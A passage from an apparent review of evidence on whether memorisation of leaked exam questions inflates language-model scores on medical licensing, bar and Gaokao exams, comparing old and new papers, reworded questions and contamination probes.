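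The scores by year are better evidence against memorisation. If the 28 points had come from remembered answers, the model should have scored about 28 points lower on the *original* questions from papers too new for it to have seen. Each English paper for medical graduates has around 175 usable questions, enough to reveal a drop of about ten points at this level of accuracy. Lasik and colleagues found no consistent decline on recent papers. In several cases the 2025 scores were close to the average for 2020–2024, and the 2026 scores did not stand out. If the newest papers were new to the model, these figures rule out memorisation as the source of all 28 points, though it could still account for a few.

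The researchers also searched the web for the questions from two of the autumn 2023 exams, and the results suggest that recall doesn't explain the losses. For the medical graduates' exam, 36 of the 194 pages they retrieved had both the question and the correct answer. For the doctors' specialist exam, they found no page with both. If recall were the cause, the changes should have lowered scores more on the graduates' exam, but Qwen3.5-122B lost 30.8 points on it and 31.5 on the specialist exam.

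They also gave six models a quiz that involved picking out the original wording of a question from among altered copies. For Qwen3.5-35B, a smaller relative of the best model, the estimated contamination was about 9% for the 2015 papers and 10% for the 2026 papers, which the researchers considered too recent to have leaked. Since the estimate was no lower for the new papers, most of the contamination the quiz detected was probably false alarms.

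Other results show directly how much scores depend on format. Google's Gemma-3-12B scored 58% on the Polish questions with numbered statements, but 3% when it had to list the true statements. In English, the same change lowered its score from 63% to 41%. It evidently had much of the medical knowledge in both languages, so the drop in Polish probably has more to do with how it wrote its answers. The "none of the answers" substitution raised the Polish score of MediPhi, a small medical model, from 33% to 61% on the graduates' exam, but lowered its English score from 63% to 20%. Lasik and colleagues attribute the gain to a bias towards that option.

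The instructions can affect scores more than the questions do. An earlier version of the test included a sample answer, "Correct answer is B", in its prompt. When the researchers removed the sample and restricted most models to valid answers, Qwen3.5-9B's score on the English graduates' exam rose from 2% to 78%, with the questions unchanged.

Some of the loss may also come from faulty questions, since the researchers selected and altered them by automatic pattern matching. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked the answers to the questions without options. In a check of 743 answers, it accepted 270 and medical experts accepted 220. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63% on the questions without options and 47% on the other altered ones, though the two sets contained different questions.

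If a model needs the multiple-choice options to reach the right answer, its exam score overstates its knowledge. That is a good reason to doubt the exam's construct validity, but not evidence of contamination.

### Writing new medical questions

In *Can ChatGPT-4o Really Pass Medical Science Exams?* (2025), Newton, Summers and colleagues wanted to know whether new questions would stop students from cheating with ChatGPT. In May and June 2024, they tested GPT-4o on official sample papers for the UK and US medical licensing exams, rewritten versions of them, and questions they wrote themselves.

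Three team members each rewrote every question on the UK paper, changing as much as they could without changing what it tested. They could change the patient's details, the answer options and their order, so many of the new versions differ in content as well as wording. Registered doctors or a subject expert checked the rewritten questions. GPT-4o got 93 or 94 of the 100 original questions right (the study's text and table differ by one), and 93, 91 and 95 on the three rewrites.

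GPT-4o got 107 of 119 questions right on the US paper. The team rewrote 27 of these questions, and GPT-4o's score went from 20 on the originals to 23, 19 and 23 on the rewritten versions. The apparent improvement means little, because GPT-4o had got an unusually large share of the 27 wrong, and scores on a sample like that tend to rise on a second attempt anyway.

Newton and colleagues also wrote 62 new questions, ten of them with images, and GPT-4o answered 60 correctly. This is good evidence that it was not just reproducing answers from published papers. A small effect is still possible, because with 100 questions a real loss of four or five points could have gone unnoticed. They also report no student results for the new questions, so we can't tell whether these were as hard as the official ones.

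The new questions resembled some material on the web. Newton and colleagues point out that there are only so many ways to test the core topics of a medical course. Their result is therefore better evidence of how GPT-4o would do on the next sitting of the exam than of how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

Format made a large difference here too. For 14 topics, the team wrote one question with the options in words and another in which the options were letters marking parts of a picture, such as regions of a brain. GPT-4o got 13 of the first kind right and 2 of the second. When the team asked it just to name the labelled parts, it got 25 of 66 right. It could not have memorised either version, so an evaluator who had published the questions in words and then altered them to use pictures would have seen a large drop in score that memorisation did not cause.

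Writing questions by hand is slow, and once published they are no longer new. Models can write them instead. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) present MedEvalArena, a medical test that evaluators can regenerate. They ran it as a round robin among six leading models. People still need to check such questions, and a model may write mostly about what it already knows well.

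### Old and new papers in two forms

An evaluator who has some questions the model cannot have seen, from a new sitting or from restricted-access items, can measure what rewording costs and subtract it. This takes four scores. The numbers here are invented:

| | Original wording | Reworded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old papers | 92% | 84% | 8 points |
| New papers | 88% | 83% | 5 points |

The gap of four points between the old and new papers in their original wording might only mean that the new ones are harder. The eight points lost on the old papers might only mean that the rewriters made the questions harder. But the new papers lost five points from rewording when the model had no memory of them to lose. If rewording costs the same on the old papers, it accounts for five of the eight points there, and the estimate of memorisation is

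(92 − 84) − (88 − 83) = 3 points.

This is the same subtraction as with comparison models, but it needs only one model. Differences in difficulty and outdated knowledge also have little effect on the result, because the method compares each exam paper with a reworded copy of itself.

The estimate assumes that rewording itself lowers scores equally on old and new questions. The same people should therefore rewrite both, from a shuffled pile, without knowing which paper a question comes from. The estimate will also be too low if the model can still recognise the reworded questions, as the results of Yang and colleagues suggest it might. Three points would then be only the part of the memorisation effect that depends on wording, and the full effect would be larger by an unknown amount.

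The method needs a lot of questions. Suppose rewording turns 12% of the answers to old questions from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, a net drop of eight points. For new questions, the figures are 9% and 4%, a net drop of five. With 200 questions in each group, the 95% interval around the three-point difference extends more than seven points in each direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the evaluator would need about 2,450 questions in each group, all of them reworded.

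### When rewording removes the old-new gap

*Test of Time* is a large study of how the way questions are constructed affects comparisons between old and new ones. It used research papers, programming problems and news, not exam questions, so its numbers don't apply directly to exams. The study began with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from 1,098 of them into problems that take more than five steps to solve. People checked the 1,690 problems and rejected 47, leaving 1,643.

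Eight models from four developers then answered the problems. Their accuracy was on average 2.19 points higher on papers published after their cutoffs than on earlier ones, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 3.78. It was higher for all eight models in physics and for six in mathematics.

The interval is probably too narrow. It treats the sixteen results, one for each model in each subject, as independent, although the models answered the same problems. If the later problems were easier, all the models would improve together. The study raises this possibility, suggesting that recent papers may contain more trivial results.

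The researchers next made fill-in-the-blank questions by deleting five terms from each paper's abstract. On 400 of the papers, accuracy fell after the cutoff by 0.7 points for o4-mini, 2.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 for Llama 4 Scout. On an earlier collection of mathematics papers, three older models lost between 3.5 and 5.3 points. The same kind of source therefore produced a decline with fill-in-the-blank questions but not with the other format. However, the declines on the 400 papers are small enough that, with about 2,000 blanks, chance alone could easily produce any one of them.

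Two further tests changed existing questions. The researchers had o4-mini rewrite 400 of the LiveCodeBench programming problems with new names, settings and test values but the same solution method. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on the newer original problems than on the older ones, but this decline was no longer clear on the rewritten problems.

The other test used multiple-choice questions about dated news events from Wikipedia. Here o4-mini reworded the question and left the options alone, which gives the four scores described above:

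| Model | Drop after cutoff, original | Drop after cutoff, reworded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.65 | 0.62 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 | 1.04 | −2.81 (a rise) | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.59 | 4.99 | 2.6 |

The differences are estimates of how much the original wording helped on older events. They are about as large as the difference in the invented example, and the study gives no uncertainty intervals for them. After rewording, GPT-4o-mini still scored five points lower on newer events than on older ones, as one would expect with news.

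The researchers used OLMo2-7B-Instruct, whose training data is public, to study why the two kinds of question about papers behave differently. They wrote one fill-in-the-blank question and one theorem problem for each of 40 papers known to be in that data. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if the model had trained slightly more on a particular document. In a sample of 10,000 training documents, the source paper ranked first in influence for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions and 17.5% of the theorem problems. It ranked in the top three for all of the fill-in-the-blank questions and 25% of the theorem problems.

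With 40 papers, those are 31 and 7 cases, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Some of the difference was to be expected, because a fill-in-the-blank question is the abstract with a few words missing, and the source contains those words. The analysis shows that a model can have trained on a document and draw on it very little when the question takes a different form, but it doesn't show whether training on a paper made the model's answer more likely to be correct.

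*Test of Time* therefore warns against treating the lack of a decline as proof of no contamination. For exams, this means that an evaluator who compares old and new papers only in reworded form may find no gap even if the model has memorised the old paper, so the comparison has to include the original wording.

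## What was found on medical and bar examinations

In most studies that compared licensing papers from before and after a model's training cutoff, the model did about as well on the new paper. Liu and colleagues tested four models on Japan's medical examination, and none scored more than 1.5 points lower on the new paper. Cirkel and colleagues found falls of up to 3.4 points on Germany's medical exams, though a harder paper may account for much of that. Other medical exams give similar results, but most of these comparisons could have missed a good deal of memorisation. The best-known bar exam result includes no comparison by date.

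### Plastic surgery, 2021 and 2022

American trainee plastic surgeons take an in-service exam of 250 multiple-choice questions every March. In spring 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's launch, Freedman and Nappier (2023), in *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the 2021 and 2022 exams. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the training cutoff for both models. The American Society of Plastic Surgeons released the 2021 exam five months before that date and the 2022 exam seven months after it.

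| Model | 2021 paper | 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51% (3rd percentile of trainees) | 54% (8th) |
| GPT-4, estimated | 78% (97th) | 75% (88th) |

Freedman and Nappier took the similar scores as a sign that neither model had trained on the 2021 paper. This is reasonable for GPT-3.5, whose score rose by three points in 2022. The trainees' results suggest that the two papers were about equally hard, so the rise is unlikely to reflect an easier paper that masked a drop. A score of 51% put a trainee at the 3rd percentile in 2021 and the 4th in 2022, and a score of 78% put a trainee at the 97th in 2021 and the 96th in 2022.

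The GPT-4 figures are much shakier. Freedman and Nappier had no programming access to GPT-4, so they typed questions into ChatGPT by hand, and only the ones GPT-3.5 had got wrong. They counted all the others as correct. To check this shortcut, they gave GPT-4 25 questions from the 2022 paper that GPT-3.5 had got right, and it answered 22 correctly. They thought this supported the estimate. But if GPT-4 gets 12% of those questions wrong, its score on the 2022 paper falls from 75% to about 68.5%, and its percentile from the 88th to about the 54th. (A sample of 25 is small, so this correction is rough too.)

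The shortcut also makes memorisation harder to see, because half of each paper counts as correct whatever GPT-4 knows. Based on the published percentages, GPT-4 correctly answered about 55% of the 120 or so questions it received from the 2021 paper and about 46% of the 112 or so from 2022. That is a drop of nine points, compared with three in the overall scores. The drop could be due to chance, since with so few questions the 95% interval runs from a rise of three points to a drop of 22. Still, Freedman and Nappier go too far in calling GPT-4's results across the two years "consistent".

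Freedman and Nappier also ran the MELD completion probe on GPT-3.5. It did not reproduce the second half of any of the 500 questions closely enough to reach the 0.95 threshold. They reported only how many questions passed the threshold, but the average similarity for each paper would also have been useful. GPT-3.5's pre-training text ended before the 2022 paper existed, so its average on that paper gives a baseline without memorisation, and a higher average on the 2021 paper would have been a warning sign. They could not run the probe on GPT-4, the model with the larger gap.

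### Three sittings of the Spanish exam

Spain ranks medical graduates for specialist training with an annual exam called the MIR. It has 200 four-option questions and ten reserve questions, and the health ministry publishes the questions and answer key. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Spanish Medical Intern Resident (MIR) Examination*, Luengo Vera, Ferro Picón and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models on the 2024 and 2025 exams and found that most did slightly worse on the 2025 exam.

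| Model | 2024 paper | 2025 paper | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miri Pro (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, further trained on medical material) | 97.6% | 95.6% | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 94.1% | 93.6% | −0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.7% | 88.7% | −4.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.3% | 86.3% | −3.0 |
| Grok Vision Beta | 87.8% | 85.3% | −2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.3% | 43.1% | −6.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.7% | 35.8% | +5.1 |

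Luengo Vera and colleagues give the raw scores out of 210, but their percentages match those scores only if 205 questions counted in 2024 and 204 in 2025. They suggest that the decline may come from two questions on the 2025 paper whose answer options had been altered as a precaution against leaked answers. Two questions out of 204 can lower a score by at most one percentage point, so they cannot explain a fall of three or four.

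Memorisation of the 2024 paper could explain part of the drop for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose cutoff of about April 2024 falls between the two sittings. The best comparison model in the table is DeepSeek Reasoner, presumably the original DeepSeek-R1. Its reported cutoff is October 2023, before either paper, and it lost only half a point. Subtracting that half point from Claude's drop leaves an excess of 3.4 points, with a 95% interval of roughly seven points either way. With GPT-4 Turbo as the comparison, the excess is about one point. The two small Llama models' scores moved by five or six points in opposite directions, which suggests how much scores can vary by chance on papers of this length.

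The candidates' results do not show whether the 2025 paper was harder, because Luengo Vera and colleagues give the best human score that year as 165 out of 210 in some places but compare the 2025 models with a best score of 186 in others.

Benito, Isla-Jover and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance on the 2024 Spanish Competitive Medical Specialty*, tested two models on what they call the MIR 2024 exam. Candidates sat it on 25 January 2025, so it must be the same exam that Luengo Vera and colleagues (March 2025) call the 2025 exam. An evaluator who relied on the 2024 label would date the exam a year too early.

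OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 in September 2024, months before candidates sat the MIR paper. On 176 questions without images, GPT-4o got 89.8% right and o1 got 92.6%. The 5,066 candidates who submitted their answers to a preparation company averaged 56.6%, and a panel of the company's instructors, working with textbooks, got 94.3%. Benito and colleagues used the models through ChatGPT, where OpenAI can update a model without changing its name, so the launch dates don't quite prove that the paper was new to the models. Otherwise this is about as clean a test as a public exam allows, and both models did roughly as well as strong models do on old papers. Memorisation is therefore not needed to explain a score of 90% on an old MIR paper.

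Scores were even higher on the next sitting's papers, from January 2026. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) used the exams for medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They tested GPT-5.2 at three reasoning-length settings, along with three Claude 4.5 models, each with two prompts. GPT-5.2 at its highest setting answered 202 of the 203 medical questions correctly, while the average candidate in medicine got 65.3%. Across all four exams, it answered 795 of the 839 questions correctly.

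OpenAI and Anthropic had released these models in late 2025. García-Hidalgo and colleagues warn that the exam date does not prove the models were not trained on the questions or similar ones, and they did not test whether they were. The warning is fair for similar questions, but it is hard to see how the exam papers themselves could have entered the training data.

The data also suggest that models can correctly answer questions most people get wrong without having been trained on the answer key, so such answers are not reliable evidence of a leak. On 147 questions, the most common answer among candidates was wrong, and on average only 24% chose the right one. The models got 79.5% of these right on a brand-new exam.

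### Medical questions without an old and a new paper

Evaluators can't compare a model's scores on old and new questions from the American medical licensing exam, because its items are confidential. They use sample questions or MedQA instead. *Collaborative intelligence in AI*, a study of several copies of GPT-4 answering as a group, used 325 official sample questions from a set released in June 2022. According to the study, GPT-4's September 2021 cutoff ensured that the model had not seen them. The cutoff does rule out exposure during pre-training if none of the questions had appeared in earlier sample sets. But the model could still have seen them during post-training, because OpenAI released it nine months after the questions were published.

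*OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 172 models that anyone can download on 93 sets of medical questions, almost all of them Chinese. The top model overall, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 81.8% across all the sets but scored 97% on the American questions, which came from MedQA and have been public for years. The 15-point gap could mean that the model had memorised MedQA, that MedQA is easier, or that the model is better in English.

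Bi and colleagues tested models on Chinese licensing exam papers from 2017 to 2024. They included several generations of the same model families, from Llama 2 to Llama 4, so their data would suit a comparison of scores on papers from before and after each model's cutoff. However, their ranking averages over all the exam sets, so it cannot show whether a model did better on the years before its cutoff. They write that testing the models without further training eliminates concerns about contamination from their procedures. This is true of leaks they might have caused themselves, but it doesn't show whether developers had already used the papers in training.

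*Large Language Models Evaluation of Medical Licensing Examination* uses all 600 questions from the 2023 Chinese exam. The examining body never officially released these questions, and the researchers obtained them from private archives. The researchers gave the models 20 question stems to complete, and none completed any of them word for word. The sample is small, so a model that could complete one in eight of the exam's stems would still have about a 7% chance of completing none of the 20. The researchers concluded that the models were reasoning and not retrieving answers, but a completion probe cannot show this. The study comes with an English file of all 600 questions and their answers, so evaluators can no longer treat the questions as private when they test later models.

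In South Korea, the society that examines trainee anaesthetists lets only its members see the papers and answers. *Performance of ChatGPT in the In-Training Examination for Anesthesiology and Pain Medicine* covers the five papers from 2018 to 2022, each with 100 questions. Because access is restricted, similar scores across the years would be weak evidence about memorisation, as with the German exams. Even with every question included, comparing the 2022 paper with the four earlier ones would reliably detect only a drop of about 16 percentage points or more, for a model that gets half the questions right.

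Other studies use exam questions that are neither restricted nor new. *Performance and Hallucination Analysis of Large Language Models on European Anesthesiology Examinations* (Andrei, Giet and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 86–94% for four models on 437 past questions, all available online. The researchers used each company's website with its default settings, which may include web search. The models could therefore have memorized the answers, looked them up or worked them out.

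One group of researchers searched for their questions directly. *AI chatbots show promise but limitations on UK medical exam questions* gives counts by specialty that add up to 423 questions. Seven of these were in C4, a public collection of web text that developers use for pre-training. All seven were about obstetrics and gynaecology and came from the website of the specialist exam in that field. A Google search limited to pages from before 2022 found 18 questions, and a search without a date limit found 90, according to the table in *AI chatbots show promise but limitations on UK medical exam questions*. (The text gives a lower number.)

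The seven questions found in C4 and the 90 found on Google did not overlap, so either search alone would have missed the questions the other found. The Google results suggest that a model with a cutoff at the end of 2021 could have been trained on 18 of these questions, while a recent model could have been trained on all 90. A contamination check on a question set therefore goes out of date for newer models, as a new exam paper does.

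### GPT-4 and the American bar exam

Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Exam, enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses it. OpenAI then announced that the model had placed in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. A simulated exam has no exam date to compare with the September 2021 cutoff, so an evaluator would have to find out when each question first became public. The main evidence against contamination is OpenAI's own text search, which flagged none of the bar exam questions but could not find paraphrases.

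Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT with a Harvard law degree, published the best-known criticism, "Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance", in 2024. Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?* summarises his argument. Martínez found that the top-10% figure compared GPT-4 with people who took the Illinois exam in February. Many of them seemed to be repeat candidates who had failed the previous July, and they scored well below candidates in general. Compared with a recent July group, GPT-4 scored at about the 69th percentile overall and the 48th on the essays. Compared with first-time candidates, it ranked slightly lower still.

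He also questioned how Katz and colleagues had marked the essays. They compared GPT-4's essays with "good answers" from a Maryland bar exam instead of having trained graders apply the bar examiners' guidelines. OpenAI declined to comment on his findings.

Neither criticism concerns memorisation. Martínez lowered GPT-4 from the 90th percentile to the 69th by comparing the same score with those of a different group of people. If GPT-4 had memorised some of the questions, that score would be too high, and so would both percentiles. His objection to the marking would apply even if every essay question had been new.

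Martínez also ran his own simulation and reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice result. (Tech Brew gives this as 297, which is the score for the whole exam.) The replication is good evidence that Katz and colleagues counted correctly, but it isn't evidence against contamination, because a model that has memorised an answer will usually give it again. Martínez's work is a good reason to distrust the 90th percentile figure, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 had seen the questions.

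### Newer bar papers in Japan and Brazil

The multiple-choice part of Japan's bar exam has 77 questions on constitutional, civil and criminal law, worth 175 points in all. Shin (2026), in *XLaw-JP-27B*, presents a small legal model built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which his company offers as a free service. To check for contamination, he ran the original Qwen model once on each of several papers, without giving it any legal texts to consult:

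| Year of paper | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out of 175 | 94 | 89 | 86 | 69 | 79 | 88 |

Qwen scored 88 points on the 2026 paper, above its average of 83.4 on the five papers up to 2024 (Shin gives this as the mean for 2019–2023, but it includes 2024). If it had memorised the older papers, it should have done better on those. The 2026 paper was probably easier than the 2024 one, since the pass mark rose from 93 to 99, but Qwen still came closer to passing in 2026, falling 11 points short compared with 14 in 2024.

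The scores show no sign of a drop, but a drop of ten points could easily have gone unnoticed, because Shin reports that repeated runs of the same system on the same paper differ by 10 to 16 points. Changing how the model selected words and allowing longer answers raised its score by 19 points on the 2024 paper and 23 on the 2026 one. Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's training data, so it is uncertain whether the 2026 paper, public since the middle of that year, was in that data. Shin concludes only that the oldest papers gave no advantage, and the evidence does not support a stronger conclusion.

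Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 173 out of 175 on the 2024 paper and 171 on the 2026 paper, apparently with the relevant statutes supplied. Both papers were public before Anthropic released the model in September 2026, so neither counts as unseen by the stricter standard. Both scores are also so close to full marks that there was almost no room for a difference between them.

In the second phase of Brazil's bar exam, candidates write legal documents and answers. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) collects 105 questions from three editions of that phase, with five questions in each of seven areas of law in each edition. The researchers chose these editions because candidates sat them in 2024, after the known training cutoffs of the models they tested. As in Spain, the official label can be misleading, since the earliest edition is numbered as a 2023 exam but candidates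 sat its second phase at the beginning of 2024. The set includes the examiners' reference answers and the number of points for each element, which makes it much easier to mark a model's essays consistently.

Marking is harder without such a guide. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a study of the Polish exam for members of the board that hears public procurement appeals, argues that human examiners remain indispensable where marks depend on the quality of the argument. It also names contamination as a related problem. Setting a new exam after the training cutoff solves contamination but doesn't make the essays easier to mark.

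The American bar exam is awkward to use for testing models on questions set after their training cutoff. Recent essay questions are clearly dated, but trained graders have to mark the answers. Multiple-choice answers can be marked in seconds, but the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) releases only some of the questions, late and under licence. Spain and Japan publish whole exam papers with answer keys every year, so evaluators there can repeat the test with each new exam.

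### Why the drops are small

By one loose measure, 99% of the MedQA test set overlaps with the open Dolma corpus, yet models score only slightly lower on new licensing papers than on old ones. Both findings can be true, partly because they concern different exam questions. MedQA is a fixed collection with no new sittings, so nobody can measure a drop from old papers to new ones on it. Models can also fail to retain questions from their training data.

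Some of the comparisons could also have missed substantial memorisation. Memorisation adds marks only on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong. The largest share of the old paper that the model could have memorised is therefore the largest drop in score that the data allow, divided by the share of the new paper that the model got wrong. The table gives this figure for the three comparisons with a cutoff between the two papers, assuming that both papers were equally hard.

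| Model and exam | Score on new paper | Drop in points (95% interval) | Could have memorised up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plastic surgery | 54% | −3 (−12 to 6) | 13% of the old paper |
| GPT-4 estimate, plastic surgery | 75% | 3 (−5 to 11) | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Spanish MIR | 89% | 4 (−2 to 10) | 85% |

The GPT-3.5 result is evidence against extensive memorisation, but the Claude result is consistent with Claude having memorised anything from none of the 2024 paper to most of it. Both results rest on a similar number of questions. The Claude result is less informative mostly because Claude scored higher, which left less room for memorisation to raise its score. GPT-5.2 missed one question out of 203 on the 2026 medical paper, so memorising an entire old paper of the same difficulty would raise its score on that paper by only about half a percentage point.

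So a small drop in score from an old paper to a new one cannot show how much of the old paper a strong model has memorised, but it does limit how much memorisation could have raised the score. A model that would get about 89% on a new paper would do nearly as well on the old one without remembering any of it. The best support for this comes from the results on Spanish papers released after the models, because recall could hardly have contributed to them.

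Those results cannot show how the models came to do so well. They may have learned medicine in a general way, or they may have trained on thousands of similar exam questions and learned which topics such exams cover and how the questions are worded. Either kind of learning would carry over to a new paper, so scores would not drop.

Shin's experiments show the effect of exam practice on a small scale. He trained Qwen further on 150 of its own correct answers to questions from the 2019–2023 papers and on 91 contract reviews. With legal texts supplied, its average score in a single run rose from 111.8 to 115.0 on the 2024 paper and from 108.3 to 115.8 on the 2026 paper, neither of which he had used in training. The gains are small compared with the variation between runs, but the trained version did better in seven of eight paired runs and tied in the other. Since the answers were Qwen's own,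 the model probably learned less about law than about how to work through questions in this format.

Models may also benefit from patterns in how examiners write answer options. García-Hidalgo and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option would score 34.6% on the four Spanish exams, compared with 25% for random guessing. They found no clear evidence that the models relied on such cues, but their analysis could not rule this out. These patterns carry over from one year's paper to the next, so comparing scores on papers set before and after the training cutoff would also fail to detect any benefit from them.

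Changing the format of the questions distinguishes general knowledge from exam practice better than using recent papers does. On the Polish medical exams, the best model did about as well on recent papers as on older ones, but its score fell by roughly 30 points when the format changed. Part of that drop occurred because the altered questions were harder.

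## What was found on the Gaokao and other university entrance examinations

In many subjects, models did about as well on new university entrance papers as on old ones, which was also true of licensing exams. The clearest exception is mathematics on the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, where GPT-4 did much worse on the 2022 questions than on earlier ones. The published results don't show whether it had memorised the older questions or the 2022 questions were harder.

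### Why the Gaokao suits this kind of test

China's examiners set new Gaokao papers every June, and copies circulate almost at once, so evaluators can test models before developers have had time to train on the questions. Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *GAOKAO-Eval*, write that the question-setters spend two months in a sealed environment and produce about 490 new questions each year. (The reference they give for this is a paper on recommending university courses, so the details need a better source.)

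The exam also has several versions. In 2024, some provinces used an older national paper, others used one of two newer ones, and Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin used their own. An evaluator can get more new questions by collecting several versions.

Much of the Gaokao consists of written answers, and a model's score can depend on who marks them. For *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) had two teachers mark each written answer, then had GPT-4 Turbo mark the same answers. On the humanities track, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 485 out of 750 with the teachers' marks and 535 with GPT-4 Turbo's. On the science track, the two methods never differed by more than 15 points. An evaluator who switched from teachers to a model between one year's paper and the next could therefore mistake the change of marker for 50 points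 of progress.

### GPT-4 on the 2022 papers

Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *AGIEval*, collected Gaokao questions with their dates and scored GPT-4 separately on those from 2022, after its September 2021 training cutoff. They compared this score with the score on the full set, which also includes the 2022 questions and so makes any difference look smaller. Subtracting the 2022 questions from the totals gives a proper old-new comparison:

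| Subject | Correct on earlier papers | Correct on 2022 papers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 126 of 162 (78%) | 27 of 37 (73%) | −5 |
| Biology | 114 of 152 (75%) | 45 of 58 (78%) | +3 |
| Chemistry | 80 of 143 (56%) | 27 of 64 (42%) | −14 |
| Physics | 76 of 195 (39%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | +1 |
| Maths, multiple choice | 151 of 304 (50%) | 14 of 47 (30%) | −20 |
| Maths, fill in the blank | 18 of 93 (19%) | 1 of 25 (4%) | −15 |

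Zhong and colleagues describe the drop outside mathematics as minor and conclude that their question set remains useful. That is fair for geography and biology but not for chemistry, and five physics questions are too few to show anything. If GPT-4 had matched its earlier accuracy in each subject, it would have got about 138 of the 236 questions from 2022 right. It got 116, a shortfall of about nine percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of three to sixteen, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

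More than half of the shortfall comes from mathematics, where GPT-4 got 15 of 72 questions right instead of the expected 28. On the multiple-choice questions it did little better than guessing. Memorisation could explain this. If GPT-4 could solve only 30% of such questions without having memorised the answers, remembering the answers to about 28% of the older ones would have raised its score on them to 50%. Memorisation can also raise scores more in subjects where the model is weak, which fits the lack of a clear drop in geography and biology.

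A harder maths paper would explain the drop just as well. Zhong and colleagues give no results for models with later cutoffs and do not break down their figures for human candidates by year. ChatGPT, their other main model from OpenAI, had the same cutoff as GPT-4, so it could not have served as a comparison. But Zhong and colleagues published their questions, so evaluators could give the same maths questions to models trained on both the old and the 2022 papers. If those models also scored about 20 points lower on the 2022 questions, those questions were probably harder.

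In the same study, GPT-4 answered 206 English questions from the SAT, the American entrance test. It scored 89% with the reading passages and 51% without them, while guessing would give about 25%. The model may have remembered the passages or the answers, since Zhong and colleagues took the questions from public websites. It may also have ruled out implausible options, as a well-prepared candidate can. When the researchers had GPT-4 write an explanation before answering, its score without the passages fell to 25%. Testing a model on new SAT questions without their passages would show how much it can score by elimination alone.

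### The 2023 paper as a supplement

Zhang and colleagues built a larger collection called GAOKAO-Bench. It has 2,811 questions from the national papers of 2010 to 2022, of which 1,781 are objective questions that a program can mark. They later added the objective questions from 2023 and compared the share of marks that six models earned on each set:

| Model | 2010–2022 | 2023 | Change in points |
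|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 72.2% | 69.8% | −2.4 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 71.6% | 71.0% | −0.6 |
| Baichuan2, 13 billion parameters | 43.9% | 41.3% | −2.6 |
| Baichuan2, 7 billion parameters | 40.5% | 37.9% | −2.6 |
| ChatGLM2-6b | 42.7% | 36.9% | −5.8 |
| ChatGLM-6b | 30.8% | 24.1% | −6.7 |

Zhang and colleagues consider these changes normal variation in difficulty. The numbers are compatible with that, but also with some memorisation. The older papers supply about 137 objective questions a year. If the 2023 set is about that size, chance alone could move a model's score by seven or eight points in either direction. The fall in all six models' scores is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems, because the models answered the same questions and a slightly harder paper would lower all their scores.

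The Baichuan2 models came out in September 2023, three months after the exam, so their developer could have trained them on both sets. Compared with these models, the March version of GPT-4 shows no excess drop, and ChatGLM-6b shows one of about four points. Both results are well within what chance could produce.

Zhang and colleagues also added up each model's marks by year and found that the totals were stable from 2013 to 2022, which they take as a sign that the exam's difficulty was stable. For GPT-4, the stable totals are also weak evidence against heavy memorisation, because the 2022 papers were newer than its cutoff. But a large drop in one subject can have little effect on the total. Multiple-choice and fill-in maths questions carry about 80 of the 750 marks on a national paper, so the drops that Zhong and colleagues found would lower the total by only about 15 marks.

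They also suggest that using human markers and giving the models no worked examples can reduce the unfair advantage from leaked questions. This seems doubtful, because a model that has memorised an answer can give it without examples, and a teacher will mark it correct.

### The 2024 papers

Lei and colleagues followed the stricter rule of testing only models released before the exam. Their open models all had weights uploaded by 4 June 2024, three days before the Gaokao began. As a benchmark, they also included GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May. OpenAI runs it on its own servers, so outsiders can be less sure that it stayed the same.

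The researchers collected the papers as soon as the exam ended. Fifty-four experienced examiners marked the written answers without knowing that they came from models, and at least three teachers reviewed each question. These are some of the totals on the newer national papers, out of 750:

| Model | Science track | Humanities track |
|---|---|---|
| WQX-20B | 468.5 | 531.5 |
| GPT-4o | 467 | 531 |
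| Qwen2-72B, text only | 465 | 546 |
| Yi-34B | 369.5 | 402.5 |
| GLM4-9B | 343 | 421 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 321 | 363 |

The totals are probably a little generous. Every model has full marks for English listening, worth 30 points, including models that cannot process sound.

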